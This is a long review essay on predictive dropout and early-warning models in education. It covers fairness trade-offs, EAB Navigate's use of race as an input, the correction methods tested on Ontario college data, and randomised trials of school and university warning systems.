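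*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research, describes three models that update a learner's dropout risk throughout an online session. All three had notable biases by first language, sex and parents' education. *FAIREDU* (2024) found that the result for disability can depend on the measure of fairness. On a dataset of student dropouts, the model was less fair with respect to debt than to disability by one measure, but the order was reversed by others. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students* (2024), by Švábenský, Verger and colleagues, tested for regional bias and found no unfairness in the predicted grades.

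A college therefore can't rely on an audit from somewhere else, even of the same type of model. It needs to compare its own scores with its students' results, which it can do without seeing inside the software.

### The same error can help or harm

If a flag brings tutoring, the students the model missed are treated unfairly. When a flag instead keeps students out of a college or an honours course, the unfairness falls on those flagged by mistake, and students the model missed gain a place.

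In the national data, the racial effect reverses depending on how a college uses the predictions. If a college used Gándara's random forest to offer tutoring, it would overlook 65% of the White students who would leave without a degree and 33% of the Black students who would. If it used the same model to reject applicants, it would turn away 19% of the Black applicants who would have graduated and 12% of the White ones. Gándara and her co-authors accept that a model with these errors might direct more support to Black and Hispanic students, but warn against using such models in admissions.

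In Virginia, the credential model's scores were too optimistic about some Black students, which would make them less likely to be offered tutoring. But if a college used the scores to choose its most promising students for an honours programme or extra aid, the same error would help those students be selected. Calling the model "biased against Black students" is therefore incomplete without saying how the college uses the scores.

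Chouldechova showed that when every flag brings the same fixed penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups of people with the same eventual outcome equals the penalty multiplied by the difference in their flag rates. Suppose a college requires every flagged student to take a $1,000 remedial course. Among students who would have succeeded anyway, the average cost per student is $44 in group A and $267 in group B, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups.

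*Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions* (2024) examined models that predicted a college's own admission decisions. Two of them wrongly predicted rejection more often for non-white applicants than for white ones, and more often for applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college than for other applicants. A prediction was wrong if it differed from the college's actual decision, so the study does not show whether the college itself was fair. But if the college had let either model decide, these applicants would more often have lost places that it had offered them.

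A flag meant to help a student can also harm them. An adviser may phone a flagged student to offer tutoring and end the call by suggesting an easier degree. Gándara and her co-authors mention the fear that predictions will steer Black and Hispanic students away from demanding subjects. If that happens, a false alarm would harm a capable student much more than an unnecessary meeting would, so a college that calls its flags supportive should check what advisers recommend to flagged students.

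### Unequal schooling as the explanation

People who build these systems rarely claim that errors fall evenly. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) argues for much wider use of AI in advising. It says that narrowing gaps between groups is the best-documented benefit of prediction, and that a biased model would widen them. The usual defence is that the model did not create the gaps. If schools have served one group badly, more of its students will fail, and any model whose flags are equally reliable for every group will raise more false alarms about that one.

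Chouldechova's equation supports this defence. In the national data, the odds of not graduating were about twice as high for Black students as for White students. If the model had caught the same share of non-graduates in both groups and its flags had been equally reliable, that difference alone would have produced a false-alarm rate of 24% for Black students, compared with 12% for White students. The actual rate for Black students was 19%, so unequal graduation rates are enough to account for the gap. The study did not test calibration, so it can't show whether the scores were unfair.

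Unequal error rates also appear where few people would suspect discrimination. *Predicting Early Dropout* (2021) compared groups of university students by nationality, sex, type and location of high school, and admission grade. The false-alarm measure differed most by admission grade. Among students who stayed in their courses, those with low grades had received higher risk scores than those with high grades, as will happen with any model that learns from admission grades.

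But the defence does not apply to the Virginia model. A calibrated score already accounts for one group failing more often, so Black and White students with the same score should pass at the same rate. They did not, and the researchers who built the model traced part of the problem to the information it used. Base rates can also mismeasure failure. The Ontario college counted students who transferred elsewhere as unsuccessful, so a group whose members often transfer would look riskier than it is.

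Even where unequal schooling explains the errors, it doesn't settle who should bear the consequences. It is a good reason to give group B more tutors, even if some of the students flagged for help don't need it. But a capable applicant from group B shouldn't be rejected because other people were poorly schooled.

### Comparison with human judgement

Defenders of predictive models compare them with human judgement on bias as well as accuracy. The mathematics gives defenders some support, since Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies however the scores are produced. A committee of experienced teachers that scored each student's risk would face the same conflict between the fairness tests.

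There is also good evidence that teachers' expectations differ by race. *Who Believes in Me?* (2016), by Seth Gershenson, Stephen Holt and Nicholas Papageorge, used the same national survey as Gándara and her co-authors, which asked two teachers how far each student would go in education. When a Black student had one Black teacher and one teacher of another race, the Black teacher tended to expect more. Since both were judging the same student, differences between students can't explain the gap.

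This shows that people are biased, but not that a particular model is less biased. To find out, researchers would need to have teachers and a model predict the same students' results in advance, then compare their errors by group. None of the college studies above did this. A simple rule that anyone can read is another alternative to a model. In Pittsburgh, both the algorithm and the simple rule were less accurate for Black students, and the algorithm was not clearly fairer than the rule.

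Mistakes by models and by people also spread differently. A teacher with low expectations affects her own classes, and next year's teacher may see the student differently. A statewide model repeats the same error at every college. But a college can correct a score more easily than a teacher's opinion.

An adviser usually sees the score and then uses her own judgement. Gándara and her co-authors recommend teaching staff which groups a model tends to misjudge, and in which direction. But an adviser can correct false alarms much more easily than missed students. She can discover a false alarm by talking to the student for ten minutes, but she is unlikely to discover a student the system missed, because it gives her no reason to call.

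## Race and income as inputs, and attempts to correct unfair scores

Many models that colleges use to produce risk scores include race, sex or family income as inputs. Deleting these inputs seems the simplest fix when a college finds that its scores treat groups of students unequally, but researchers who agree that the scores can be unfair disagree about whether deleting them makes the scores any fairer.

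### The case against using them

Suppose two new students, one of them Black, have the same high school marks and are taking the same number of credits. If Black students have left their college more often in the past and the model uses race, the Black student will probably get the higher risk score. Other people's results count against her, as with England's 2020 grades. A student whose score is high because of missed classes can start attending, but a student cannot change the part of a score that comes from race.

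Using race as an input also makes risk scores reflect a college's past failures. If a college advised its Black students badly for ten years and many left, a model trained on those years will give new Black students higher risk scores, even if the advising has since improved.

Advisers can't do much with the information either. Learning that race raised a student's score gives an adviser nothing to ask about, unlike learning that the student has gone from five courses to three. Family income is a partial exception, because it may prompt the adviser to check whether the student has applied for a grant. But asking students about money would work at least as well, and would also find a student whose father has just lost his job.

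*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by Ryan Baker and three co-authors, weighs these arguments and adds that demographic categories are crude. The category "Asian", for example, may cover both the daughter of Hmong refugees and the son of Korean surgeons. The paper also considers the opposing claims that demographic inputs improve a model's performance and that leaving them out is a form of "colour-blind" racism. It concludes that, on balance, colleges should use demographic data to check whether a model is fair rather than as inputs, though the choice depends partly on the setting.

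### EAB Navigate

The best-known dispute over race as an input concerns Navigate, advising software from the American company EAB. In March 2021, when more than 500 colleges were using it, the news organisation The Markup published an investigation by Todd Feathers, who had obtained data from four public universities: Texas A&M, Houston, Massachusetts Amherst and Wisconsin-Milwaukee. According to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), the software rated Black students there as high-risk at up to four times the rate of White students. That gap alone doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, since Black students may also have left more often. But the investigation also found that the universities' models used race, in some cases as a "high impact predictor".

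EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) for Milwaukee defines an input as "high impact" if it accounts for more than 5% of the variation in scores. EAB trained several regression models, each for students at a different stage, on people who had entered the university between 2006 and 2018. The models estimate the chance that a student will still be enrolled the next term or will have graduated, so a low score means high risk. Race was a high-impact input for students who had not yet enrolled and for those on their first day. Once students had earned credits, race was only a minor input, and marks and course load mattered more.

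EAB's equivalent report for South Dakota State University lists race as a minor input at every stage. But EAB notes that an input with a large effect on a few students does not count as high impact. South Dakota State has few Black students, so race could change their scores a great deal and still be listed as minor.

EAB's accuracy figures show some benefit from the models as a whole. At Milwaukee, the model had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for a model that used only college marks. If advisers contacted a quarter of all students, they would reach 47% of those about to leave by using the model, 35% by using marks and 25% by choosing at random. EAB does not report how much of the gain came from race, which a university would need to know before deciding whether to keep race as an input.

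The worry at these universities was more about which subjects students would study than about who got extra help. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) describes a feature called Major Explorer, which showed advisers how a student's risk might fall if she changed subject. Experts told The Markup that it would probably push Black students out of science and mathematics. The Milwaukee report suggests how this could happen. One of the model's inputs is the average success of all students in the same subject, so a chemistry student could improve her score by moving to a subject that fewer people leave, even if the move didn't make her more likely to stay.

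EAB's Milwaukee report warns that its inputs are not necessarily causes and recommends against acting on any single input without other evidence. But EAB's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2018), a guide for its college clients, says the software reduces 60 variables to "the few things that are truly having an impact on students". An adviser who had read only the guide could reasonably have mistaken a correlation for a cause.

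In response to the investigation, Texas A&M removed the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models that did not use race. Massachusetts appeared to have hidden the scores from some users but would not confirm it. Houston changed nothing, and Milwaukee, South Dakota State and two other universities did not answer questions. EAB said its clients disagreed about using demographic data and that it was reviewing the practice with them.

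Ed Venit, an EAB executive, had told Feathers that universities chose their own variables and that race was included to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action". Race could serve that purpose only if universities knew how the model used it. But administrators at Texas A&M were unaware that their model used race, and representatives of Massachusetts and Milwaukee said they did not know exactly how the software weighed it. MuckRock's *UMass EAB data request*, the record of a public-records request, shows that Massachusetts said it did not hold EAB's reports on the predictive model.

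In *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor*, The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education quotes Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that "it takes very, very few steps" to go from using race to reduce disparities to doing further harm.

### The case for using race

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that hiding race from a model can make its results both less accurate and less fair, and that concern for fairness should affect how a college uses predictions but not how it makes them.

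For example, a college choosing 100 students may want both good marks and a diverse class, and so decide to admit 20 Black applicants and 80 others. To choose those likely to earn the best marks, it needs the most accurate ranking within each group. If it cared more about diversity, it might admit 30 Black applicants instead, and might set a different threshold for each group, but it would still have no reason to prefer a less accurate ranking.

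Including race can improve a model's ranking of applicants when an input predicts results differently for different groups. Suppose high school marks predict college results better than test scores do for Black applicants, while the reverse is true for White applicants. A simple model without race has to give each input one weight for everybody, so it will put some applicants in both groups in the wrong order.

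Kleinberg and colleagues tested the use of race as an input with data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed a national sample of American students. They built several models to choose applicants who would earn high marks in college. According to an essay in Inside Higher Ed, the model that used race admitted a more diverse class than the race-blind model, and fewer of the students it admitted went on to earn low marks. The relationship between test scores and college marks differed by race, and only a model that used race could account for this.

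The finding comes from a simulation based on students who reached college in the 1990s, and it concerns a college that wants diversity and sets its thresholds carefully. That situation is very different from a university that doesn't know race is in its model and leaves advisers to interpret a red mark. A later paper, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), extended the argument to private firms, but there it depends on the firm disclosing its data, training procedure and decision rule. EAB, however, told Milwaukee that the details of some of its inputs were proprietary.

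A finding from Virginia's community colleges gives some support for using race as an input. A model there that predicted whether students would pass a course did not use race, and it overestimated Black students' chances. Adding race might have corrected this and helped more of them get tutoring. In admissions, the same correction would hurt Black students, and American law now limits the use of race.

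### Stand-ins for race

A model that leaves out race can still include data connected with it. Iris Palmer, who wrote a guide to predictive analytics for colleges at the think tank New America, told The Markup that algorithms can predict race from combinations such as postcode, high school name and family income. This can happen without anyone intending it.

A hypothetical college has 200 students, half from Eastside High and half from Westside High. Whichever school they attended, 30% of Black students and 10% of White students leave the college. One model uses race, and the other uses only the name of the high school.

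| | Number who leave | Risk score using race | Risk score using high school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students from Eastside | 24 of 80 | 30% | 26% |
| White students from Eastside | 2 of 20 | 10% | 26% |
| Black students from Westside | 6 of 20 | 30% | 14% |
| White students from Westside | 8 of 80 | 10% | 14% |

Deleting race narrows the gap between the average scores of Black and White students from 20 points to about 7. Some gap remains because a student's high school partly predicts their race. The model now overestimates the risk for White students from Eastside, because of their classmates, and underestimates it for Black students from Westside. If the college has 100 places for tutoring, the model with race would give them all to Black students, 30 of whom would otherwise leave. The model without race would give them all to Eastside students, 26 of whom would otherwise leave.

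The national study by Gándara and her co-authors used models that kept race as one of many inputs. Education Week (2024), reporting on the study, notes that college entrance exam scores are closely linked to race. Low scores may also be a less accurate guide to whether Black and Hispanic students will earn a degree. A college that removed race from its model but kept the exam scores would still have that problem.

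Studies that remove race find effects of very different sizes. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021), Renzhe Yu, Hansol Lee and René Kizilcec used the records of 93,457 students at a large American university to predict who would drop out after a year. They trained models with and without sex, minority status, financial need and whether a student was the first in their family to attend college. Including these attributes did not change overall performance and made the predictions only marginally fairer.

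Removing race had a larger effect in a study of admissions. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) trained models to rank applicants to a selective college and found that taking out race made the top group less diverse without making it meaningfully stronger academically. It also made results more arbitrary for most applicants, which the study measured by retraining the same kind of model on different random samples of the same data. Under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants were in the top 20% every time. If the models had agreed perfectly, the figure would have been 20%.

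These results may differ because the models had different data to work with. Yu and his co-authors could use a year of college records, which an admissions model doesn't have. In EAB's Milwaukee report, race also ranked lower as a predictor once students had college marks. In *Identifying Factors That Influence Course Success Rates*, on EAB's blog, Baham (2022) reports that what happens at college, rather than factors such as high school preparation or family income, explained nearly 90% of why students at Mississippi State University persisted. This is one university's internal estimate on a vendor's site, but it fits the same pattern. A college that waits until the end of the first term probably loses little by leaving out race and income, but the decision is harder for applicants and new students, who don't have college marks yet.

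Race is still worth recording when a model doesn't use it. According to *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, experts broadly agree that blinding a model to race or sex does not prevent discriminatory results, and discarding the data makes them harder to detect. Baker's advice to keep the information for checking addresses this problem but not Kleinberg's point, because a college that finds an unfair gap still has to correct it.

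### Changing the data, the training or the scores

In *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) follow the standard practice of grouping corrections by when they happen. A developer can change the data before training, change the training itself, or adjust the model's results afterwards.

The usual change to the data is to balance it by adding or copying records of underrepresented students, which has had mixed results. Hadis Anahideh, who worked on the national study with Gándara, told Education Week that common techniques for reducing bias were "not really effective", and that adding more examples of successful students from different backgrounds was not enough. Researchers found the same at Virginia's colleges when they balanced the races in training. But Hinkenhuis and colleagues cite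 a study in which balancing the classes in a student performance dataset improved measures of fairness.

*FAIREDU*, the 2024 paper that compared several measures of fairness, also proposes a way to correct the data. The method uses regression to estimate how far each input depends on characteristics such as sex, race and age, removes that part, and trains the model on what is left. In the paper's experiments, this improved fairness for several characteristics at once with little loss of accuracy. In the made-up college, it would remove the part of the high school's name that stands in for race. Kleinberg and his co-authors would object that this discards information a college could use to find students who need help. They would be right in that example, because the model would have nothing left to rank students by.

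Corrections during training usually involve two models. One predicts whether a student will fail, and the other is trained to predict the student's sex or age from the first model's internal calculations. The developer penalises the first model whenever the second is right, which pushes the first towards predictions that don't depend on those characteristics. Hinkenhuis and colleagues built such a system with Open University data, training the second model to predict gender, age, home area and educational background. They added a setting, from 0 to 1, that was meant to let a college choose how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

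In both versions of the experiment, the basic model predicted well, but turning the dial between accuracy and fairness produced little systematic change in either. The experiment tested one complicated design, so it doesn't rule out simpler ones, but it does count against the idea that a college can simply choose its preferred balance.

### "Fairness theatre" in Ontario

Most colleges could not use either approach, because they buy their software from vendors that control the data and the training. They can only adjust the scores the software produces. McConvey and colleagues tested what a college could achieve this way, using the 168,550 Ontario records and the replica model described earlier. The model's 46 inputs include age, gender, funding source and part of the postcode. The researchers treated it as a vendor product that they could not inspect or retrain.

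They began with seven published methods. One could handle only two groups at a time, and would have needed months of computing to compare domestic with international students, so they dropped it. The other six were:

- *GetFair*, which searches for a single threshold that balances fairness and accuracy.
- *Decoupled classifiers*, which adjust the scores separately for each group.
- *Reject option*, which changes the results of borderline students according to their group.
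- *Modification with bias scores* (MBS), which reverses the predictions that contribute most to an unfair gap.
- *Bias mitigation*, which reverses a prediction if a second model suggests that it depended on the student's group.
- *Group-balanced conformal prediction* (GBCP), which sets a separate threshold for each group so that the same share of each is flagged.

The table shows how each method performed on the test records when it tried to even out the treatment of domestic and international students. It lists the paper's "false positives" as missed students.

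| | Domestic: flagged | Domestic: failing students missed | International: flagged | International: failing students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 24.4% | 43.8% | 8.4% | 56.3% |
| GetFair | 20.6% | 49.9% | 8.4% | 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24.4% | 43.8% | 8.4% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 28.7% | 38.4% | 7.9% | 58.2% |
| MBS | 24.4% | 43.8% | 8.8% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | 24.4% | 43.8% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
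| GBCP | 53.0% | 16.4% | 56.4% | 8.7% |

Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions here, and MBS changed only 76. GetFair brought the two groups' flag rates closer together by flagging fewer domestic students, but this meant missing more of the domestic students who were going to fail.

GBCP came closest to equal flag rates and found most of the struggling students. It also flagged half of the international students who would have succeeded, up from 1.9%. McConvey and colleagues point out that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. That is a fair objection to flagging half the college, but the researchers chose that target. A target of about 18%, the share flagged before any adjustment, would have been more manageable for the advisers, though it would still have moved help from domestic to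 international students.

Reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap they were meant to close. Both require the disadvantaged group to be specified, and the researchers' versions used the smallest group. There were fewer international students than domestic ones, so the methods made it easier for international students to avoid a flag, although the model already flagged them much less often. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and did the same in each of 20 repeated runs. The published rates imply that roughly 570 of the 706 did not complete their programme, and if a flag brings help, the method took that help away from them.

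The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the higher flag rate as disadvantaged. Reject option cut the gap in flag rates from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the share of failing domestic students whom the system missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its procedure assumed that the disadvantaged group would be a minority, and domestic students are the majority.

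Part of the trouble is deciding which group is disadvantaged. These methods treat a prediction of success as the favourable result, as it would be for a loan applicant. But in a warning system that offers tutoring, being flagged may be the favourable result. International students were better off if flags are a burden and worse off if flags bring help, so no formula could have identified the disadvantaged group without information about what the college does after a flag.

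MBS is the clearest example of what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre", an adjustment that improves the figures on a college's dashboard while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. When they applied it to gender, it cut the gap between men's and women's false-alarm rates from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by flagging very few students. The share of failing women the system missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the share of failing men it missed rose from 40.6% to 73.4%.

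The methods made little difference for the 42 students whose gender was "unknown". GetFair and reject option each wrongly flagged one fewer successful student but missed three more students who went on to fail. The group was too small to tune or judge a correction reliably.

The study covers only one college, its replica may not behave like the vendor's system, and its data had no usable information on race or income. The researchers chose the rule that misdirected two of the methods when they adapted them, so the result shows the danger of careless implementation, not that correction must fail. But a vendor or a busy data office could make the same choice, and the college might never notice.

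In Virginia, by contrast, researchers had measured which students' scores were too optimistic and knew that flagged students would get tutoring. In simulation, their correction worked as intended, although White students lost places. Correcting scores afterward seems to work best when a college has checked them against its own results, decided which error matters most, and accepted that some students will lose out.

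### Fair scores and unjust schools

Some critics think that attempts to correct unfair scores focus on the wrong problem. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) that an educational system can perform equally well for every group and still reproduce injustice. They say that fairness researchers usually assume the technology is beneficial and examine only whether its benefits reach everyone. This leaves out whether students wanted the prediction, who chose the goal, and why some groups fail more often.

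Madaio and colleagues compare this with the history of testing. For about sixty years, test designers have checked whether exam questions work differently for students of different races and sexes. Early American college entrance tests included questions that required knowledge of polo and regattas, and designers learned to remove such questions by comparing groups' results. Madaio and colleagues accept that these checks made the tests more consistent, but say that they pushed aside harder questions, such as what "ability" meant and whom a properly working test might harm.

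Madaio and colleagues object that a model can be fair and still leave the cause of students' failure in place. For example, a model might flag many students at a school without a chemistry teacher as likely to fail chemistry, with the same error rates for every race. Its predictions would be accurate, and it would pass a fairness audit. The school could tutor each flagged student, but the next year's class would need tutoring too because the school would still have no chemistry teacher. They want researchers to consider different designs, and sometimes to refuse a technology altogether.

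Defenders can reply that a student who is failing chemistry in October can't wait for the state to fix teacher recruitment. She will have left school before most reforms take effect, and a tutor could help her this term. Tutoring her doesn't prevent the school from also hiring a teacher. A list showing that half the flagged students attend one school could also help make the case for more money.

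This is a strong reply to anyone who would put off early help until schooling is fair. It is weaker if the software replaces other spending. Feathers notes that universities adopted predictive software while public funding was falling, with 41 American states giving colleges less per student in 2018 than in 2008, by an average of 13%. EAB marketed Navigate to universities short of money as a way to direct scarce resources and keep students enrolled. That doesn't show that software caused any cuts, but a university could easily buy it without hiring the advisers to help the students it flags. The reply also assumes that the help works once students get it.

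## Whether predicting failure helps to prevent it

Suppose tutoring would cut one student's chance of failing a course from 90% to 88%, and another's from 45% to 30%. A school that gives its 100 tutoring places to the students most likely to fail will choose students like the first and prevent 2 failures. If it chose students like the second, it would prevent 15.

The benefit of help for students with record x can be written as:

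b(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Here r₀ is a student's risk without the help and r₁ is the same student's risk with it. A dropout model estimates only r₀, because it is trained on the outcomes of earlier students, most of whom did not get the help. Nobody can observe both risks for one student, since each student either gets the help or doesn't. Researchers can estimate the difference by offering the help to some students at random and comparing them with similar students who were not offered it.

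Critics argue that a school can have perfect forecasts and still choose the wrong students to help. Flagging students is meant to prevent failures, and the number it prevents depends on how much the flagged students would benefit from help (b), but the model ranks students by their risk of failing without it (r₀). Most people in the debate accept this but dispute how often the two rankings differ in practice. High-risk students have more room to improve, so they might be expected to gain most, but they may also have problems that an hour of tutoring can't fix.

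### Reminders to renew student aid

American college students must reapply for federal aid every year, and many forget. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses an experiment at the City University of New York to compare ways of choosing whom to remind. In 2017 the experiment covered 25,167 students at three community colleges who had not renewed by February. A random half received texts and emails telling them, for example, that they could reuse last year's tax information, while the other half got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June priority deadline from 37% to 43%. A second round in 2018, with 40,638 students, raised it from 38% to 50%.

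Athey and her co-authors then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university could have reminded only half of the students. They tried several ways of picking the half, testing each on students whose results it had not learned from. One method picked the students most at risk, meaning those least likely to apply without a reminder. Another used a "causal forest", which builds thousands of decision trees. Each tree uses facts such as age and marks to split students into groups that differ as much as possible in the effect of the reminder. The forest estimates a student's benefit by comparing reminded and unreminded students who usually land in the same groups as she does.

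| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the full gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | A half |
| Largest benefit, according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest benefit, according to a simpler model | 75% |

Reminding the students least likely to apply worked worse than choosing students at random. Reminding those already most likely to apply did well. Some of the least likely applicants had dropped out during the year, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

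The simpler model in the last row predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder multiplied every student's odds (the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying) by the same amount. If a reminder multiplies the odds by 1.5, a 10% chance of applying rises to 14%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 90% chance to 93%. Students in the middle gain most, and the best policy in the experiment was to remind them first and the least likely applicants last.

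A reminder is a very light form of help, though, and it costs so little that a college would do best to send it to everyone. The deadline was also not binding, so students who missed it did not necessarily lose their aid. Athey and colleagues expect the relationship between risk and benefit to vary from case to case, and a Dutch experiment found the opposite of their result. *Does intensive coaching reduce school dropout?* (van der Steeg, van Elk and Webbink, 2015) studied coaches who were assigned to students at random and helped them with their studies, personal problems and internships. One year of coaching cut dropout from 17% to 10%, and it worked best for the students who had been most likely to drop out.

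Choosing students by risk may therefore work well for intensive help but poorly for a text message, and a school cannot tell from the risk scores which is true of the help it offers.

### The claims of students in most need

Someone who defends choosing students by risk can accept all of this and still say that the student with a 90% chance of failing should come first, because she is worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a general version of this idea the Priority View, according to which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are.

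In the opening example, the tutoring lowers one student's risk of failing by 15 points and the other's by 2. Choosing the second student, who is worse off, is right only if a given reduction in risk matters at least seven and a half times as much for her. Some people would accept a ratio of two or three, but few would accept seven and a half, at least when she will almost certainly fail the course anyway.

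But choosing by benefit can be unfair too. If a homework programme works best for children whose parents check the homework, a school that ranks pupils by expected benefit will give it to those children and pass over the ones with nobody at home in the evening. Counting failures also leaves out some benefits, because a student who fails algebra despite having a tutor may still have learned some of it.

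The neediest student's moral claim is best understood as a claim to help that works for her. If tutoring lowers her risk of failing by only 2 points, she has a good complaint against the school, but giving her another place on the tutoring list doesn't address it. She may need a coach, a doctor or somewhere quiet to live instead.

### Better predictions or more help

Schools often have to decide whether to spend money on finding students who need help or on helping them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues that developers test most prediction systems for accuracy but don't have to show that the systems improve anyone's life. It points out that institutions use predictions to ration scarce help, when providing more help might serve their goals better than rationing it more precisely. It also says institutions should count the full cost of a model, including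 the staff time needed to run it, and compare the model with the simple rules they would otherwise use.

In the invented school from the beginning, 100 of the 1,000 students will fail, and the model flags 100 students, including 60 of those who will fail. If the school tutors every flagged student, and tutoring prevents one in five of the failures that would otherwise happen among them, it prevents 12 of the 100 failures.

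| Change | Failures prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| A perfect model, with 100 right flags out of 100 | 20 |
| Twice as many places, reaching 80 of the students who will fail | 16 |
| Tutoring that prevents two failures in five | 24 |

Doubling the effect of the tutoring would prevent more failures than even perfect prediction, which no school can buy. A realistic improvement in the software might find 65 of the failing students and prevent one more failure. This comparison does not account for cost, and better tutoring may be the most expensive change. Still, it suggests that a school with a decent list of students predicted to fail and weak tutoring should put any additional money into the tutoring.

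### Trials in schools

Many colleges judge their systems by comparing students who accepted help with those who didn't. Eastern Washington University's *Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that students who engaged with its outreach were about 13 percentage points more likely to stay enrolled, and equates this to 528 extra students and $4.57 million in tuition over five years. But a student who replies to the university's emails is probably more committed than one who ignores them, so much of the gap might exist without the help. Randomised trials avoid this problem because they offer help to students chosen at random.

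Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, ran such a trial in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, with 37,671 students in their first two years. In 2014–15, 37 of the schools adopted an early warning system and 36 carried on as usual. The system used simple rules rather than a trained model. According to THE Journal's *Study* (2017), it flagged students who had missed 10% of class time, failed a course, been suspended, had a grade average below 2.0, or fallen too far behind to move up a grade. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* lists the seven steps school teams were supposed to follow, from assigning roles and reading the data to choosing help and checking whether it had worked.

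| After one year | Schools with the system | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed 10% or more of class time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

The gaps in absence and course failure were statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. The gap in low grade averages was not significant, although the average grade was slightly higher in the schools with the system (2.98 versus 2.87).

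Oddly, fewer students failed a course, but just as many fell behind on credits. Perhaps the system mostly helped students who would have failed only one course, and a student can do that and still graduate on time. The trial did not follow students to graduation, and Faria and colleagues caution that better attendance and marks may not lead to more diplomas, because the research linking them is only correlational.

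How the system worked is also unclear. Nearly all the schools using it carried out the seven steps poorly. They did not review their data more often than the other schools or offer more or different help, but they were more likely to have a team responsible for at-risk students. Teachers may have started asking after absent students once someone was keeping a list, but the trial can't confirm this.

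The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Education, funded a second trial that gave schools more support. *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (2012), the institute's plan, set the trial in Alabama high schools where fewer than 80% of students graduated. This system also used plain indicators, namely ninth-graders' attendance, behaviour and grades. Each participating school got a half-time facilitator, who brought the latest data to a team of teachers and counsellors. The team met every two weeks to plan help for students with warning signs.

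*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 41 schools. The intervention did not significantly improve either of the two outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, the attendance rate and the share of course credits earned. Fewer students were chronically absent, but course failure did not clearly differ. The researchers were from Johns Hopkins, the university that had developed the intervention, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success.

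They think the result was weak partly because schools in the comparison group had already read the research on early warnings and were doing much the same things. That is a fair explanation, and it means that a school with ordinary good practice may gain little by paying for the full programme. The Institute of Education Sciences estimated the cost at about $44,000 per school a year, or $440 per student for the planned 100 ninth-graders per school.

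Diplomas Now, a more intensive American programme, sends extra adults into schools, including young volunteers and case managers, and uses simple indicators to decide which students they should help. MDRC's *Addressing Early Warning Indicators* describes a trial in 62 secondary schools, 32 of which were randomly assigned to the programme. The programme raised the share of students in sixth or ninth grade who had no warning signs.

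A far larger trial took place in Guatemala, where nearly 40% of sixth-graders leave before finishing lower secondary school. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) evaluated a government programme in a sample of 4,000 primary schools. The programme used official records to identify sixth-graders at risk and trained their schools to respond. Dropout between primary and secondary school fell by 1.3 percentage points in the schools assigned to the programme, and by about 3 points in those that took part. These effects are small, but the programme cost less than $3 per student. For a government that can't afford half-time facilitators, this is probably the most encouraging result from the school trials.

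### Trials in universities

Universities have been more willing than schools to test systems that use trained models. In a randomised experiment at a large university in Amsterdam, Plak and colleagues gave student counsellors a risk prediction for each first-year student. Their paper, *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, reports that the system accurately identified students at risk but reduced neither dropout nor poor marks. The researchers suggest that counsellors may need advice on how to help flagged students as well as the predictions.

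Britain's Open University got a better result by acting on its predictions directly. Herodotou and colleagues (2020) sent motivational messages to a random selection of students whose predicted chance of completing was between 31% and 40%. According to the summary in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025), significantly more of the contacted students stayed. The university had not contacted the students with the very lowest chances. That fits the New York finding about reminders, but the trial covered only one band of risk, so it can't show whether messages would have worked better or worse for other students.

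*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (December 2025) evaluates a newer system at Massey University in New Zealand. A machine-learning model trained on 250,000 past student records estimates daily how likely each student is to complete a qualification. Support staff use the estimate, among other things, to decide whom to email, text or phone. Between 2022 and 2024 they supported 1,859 students, most of whom had only one recorded case.

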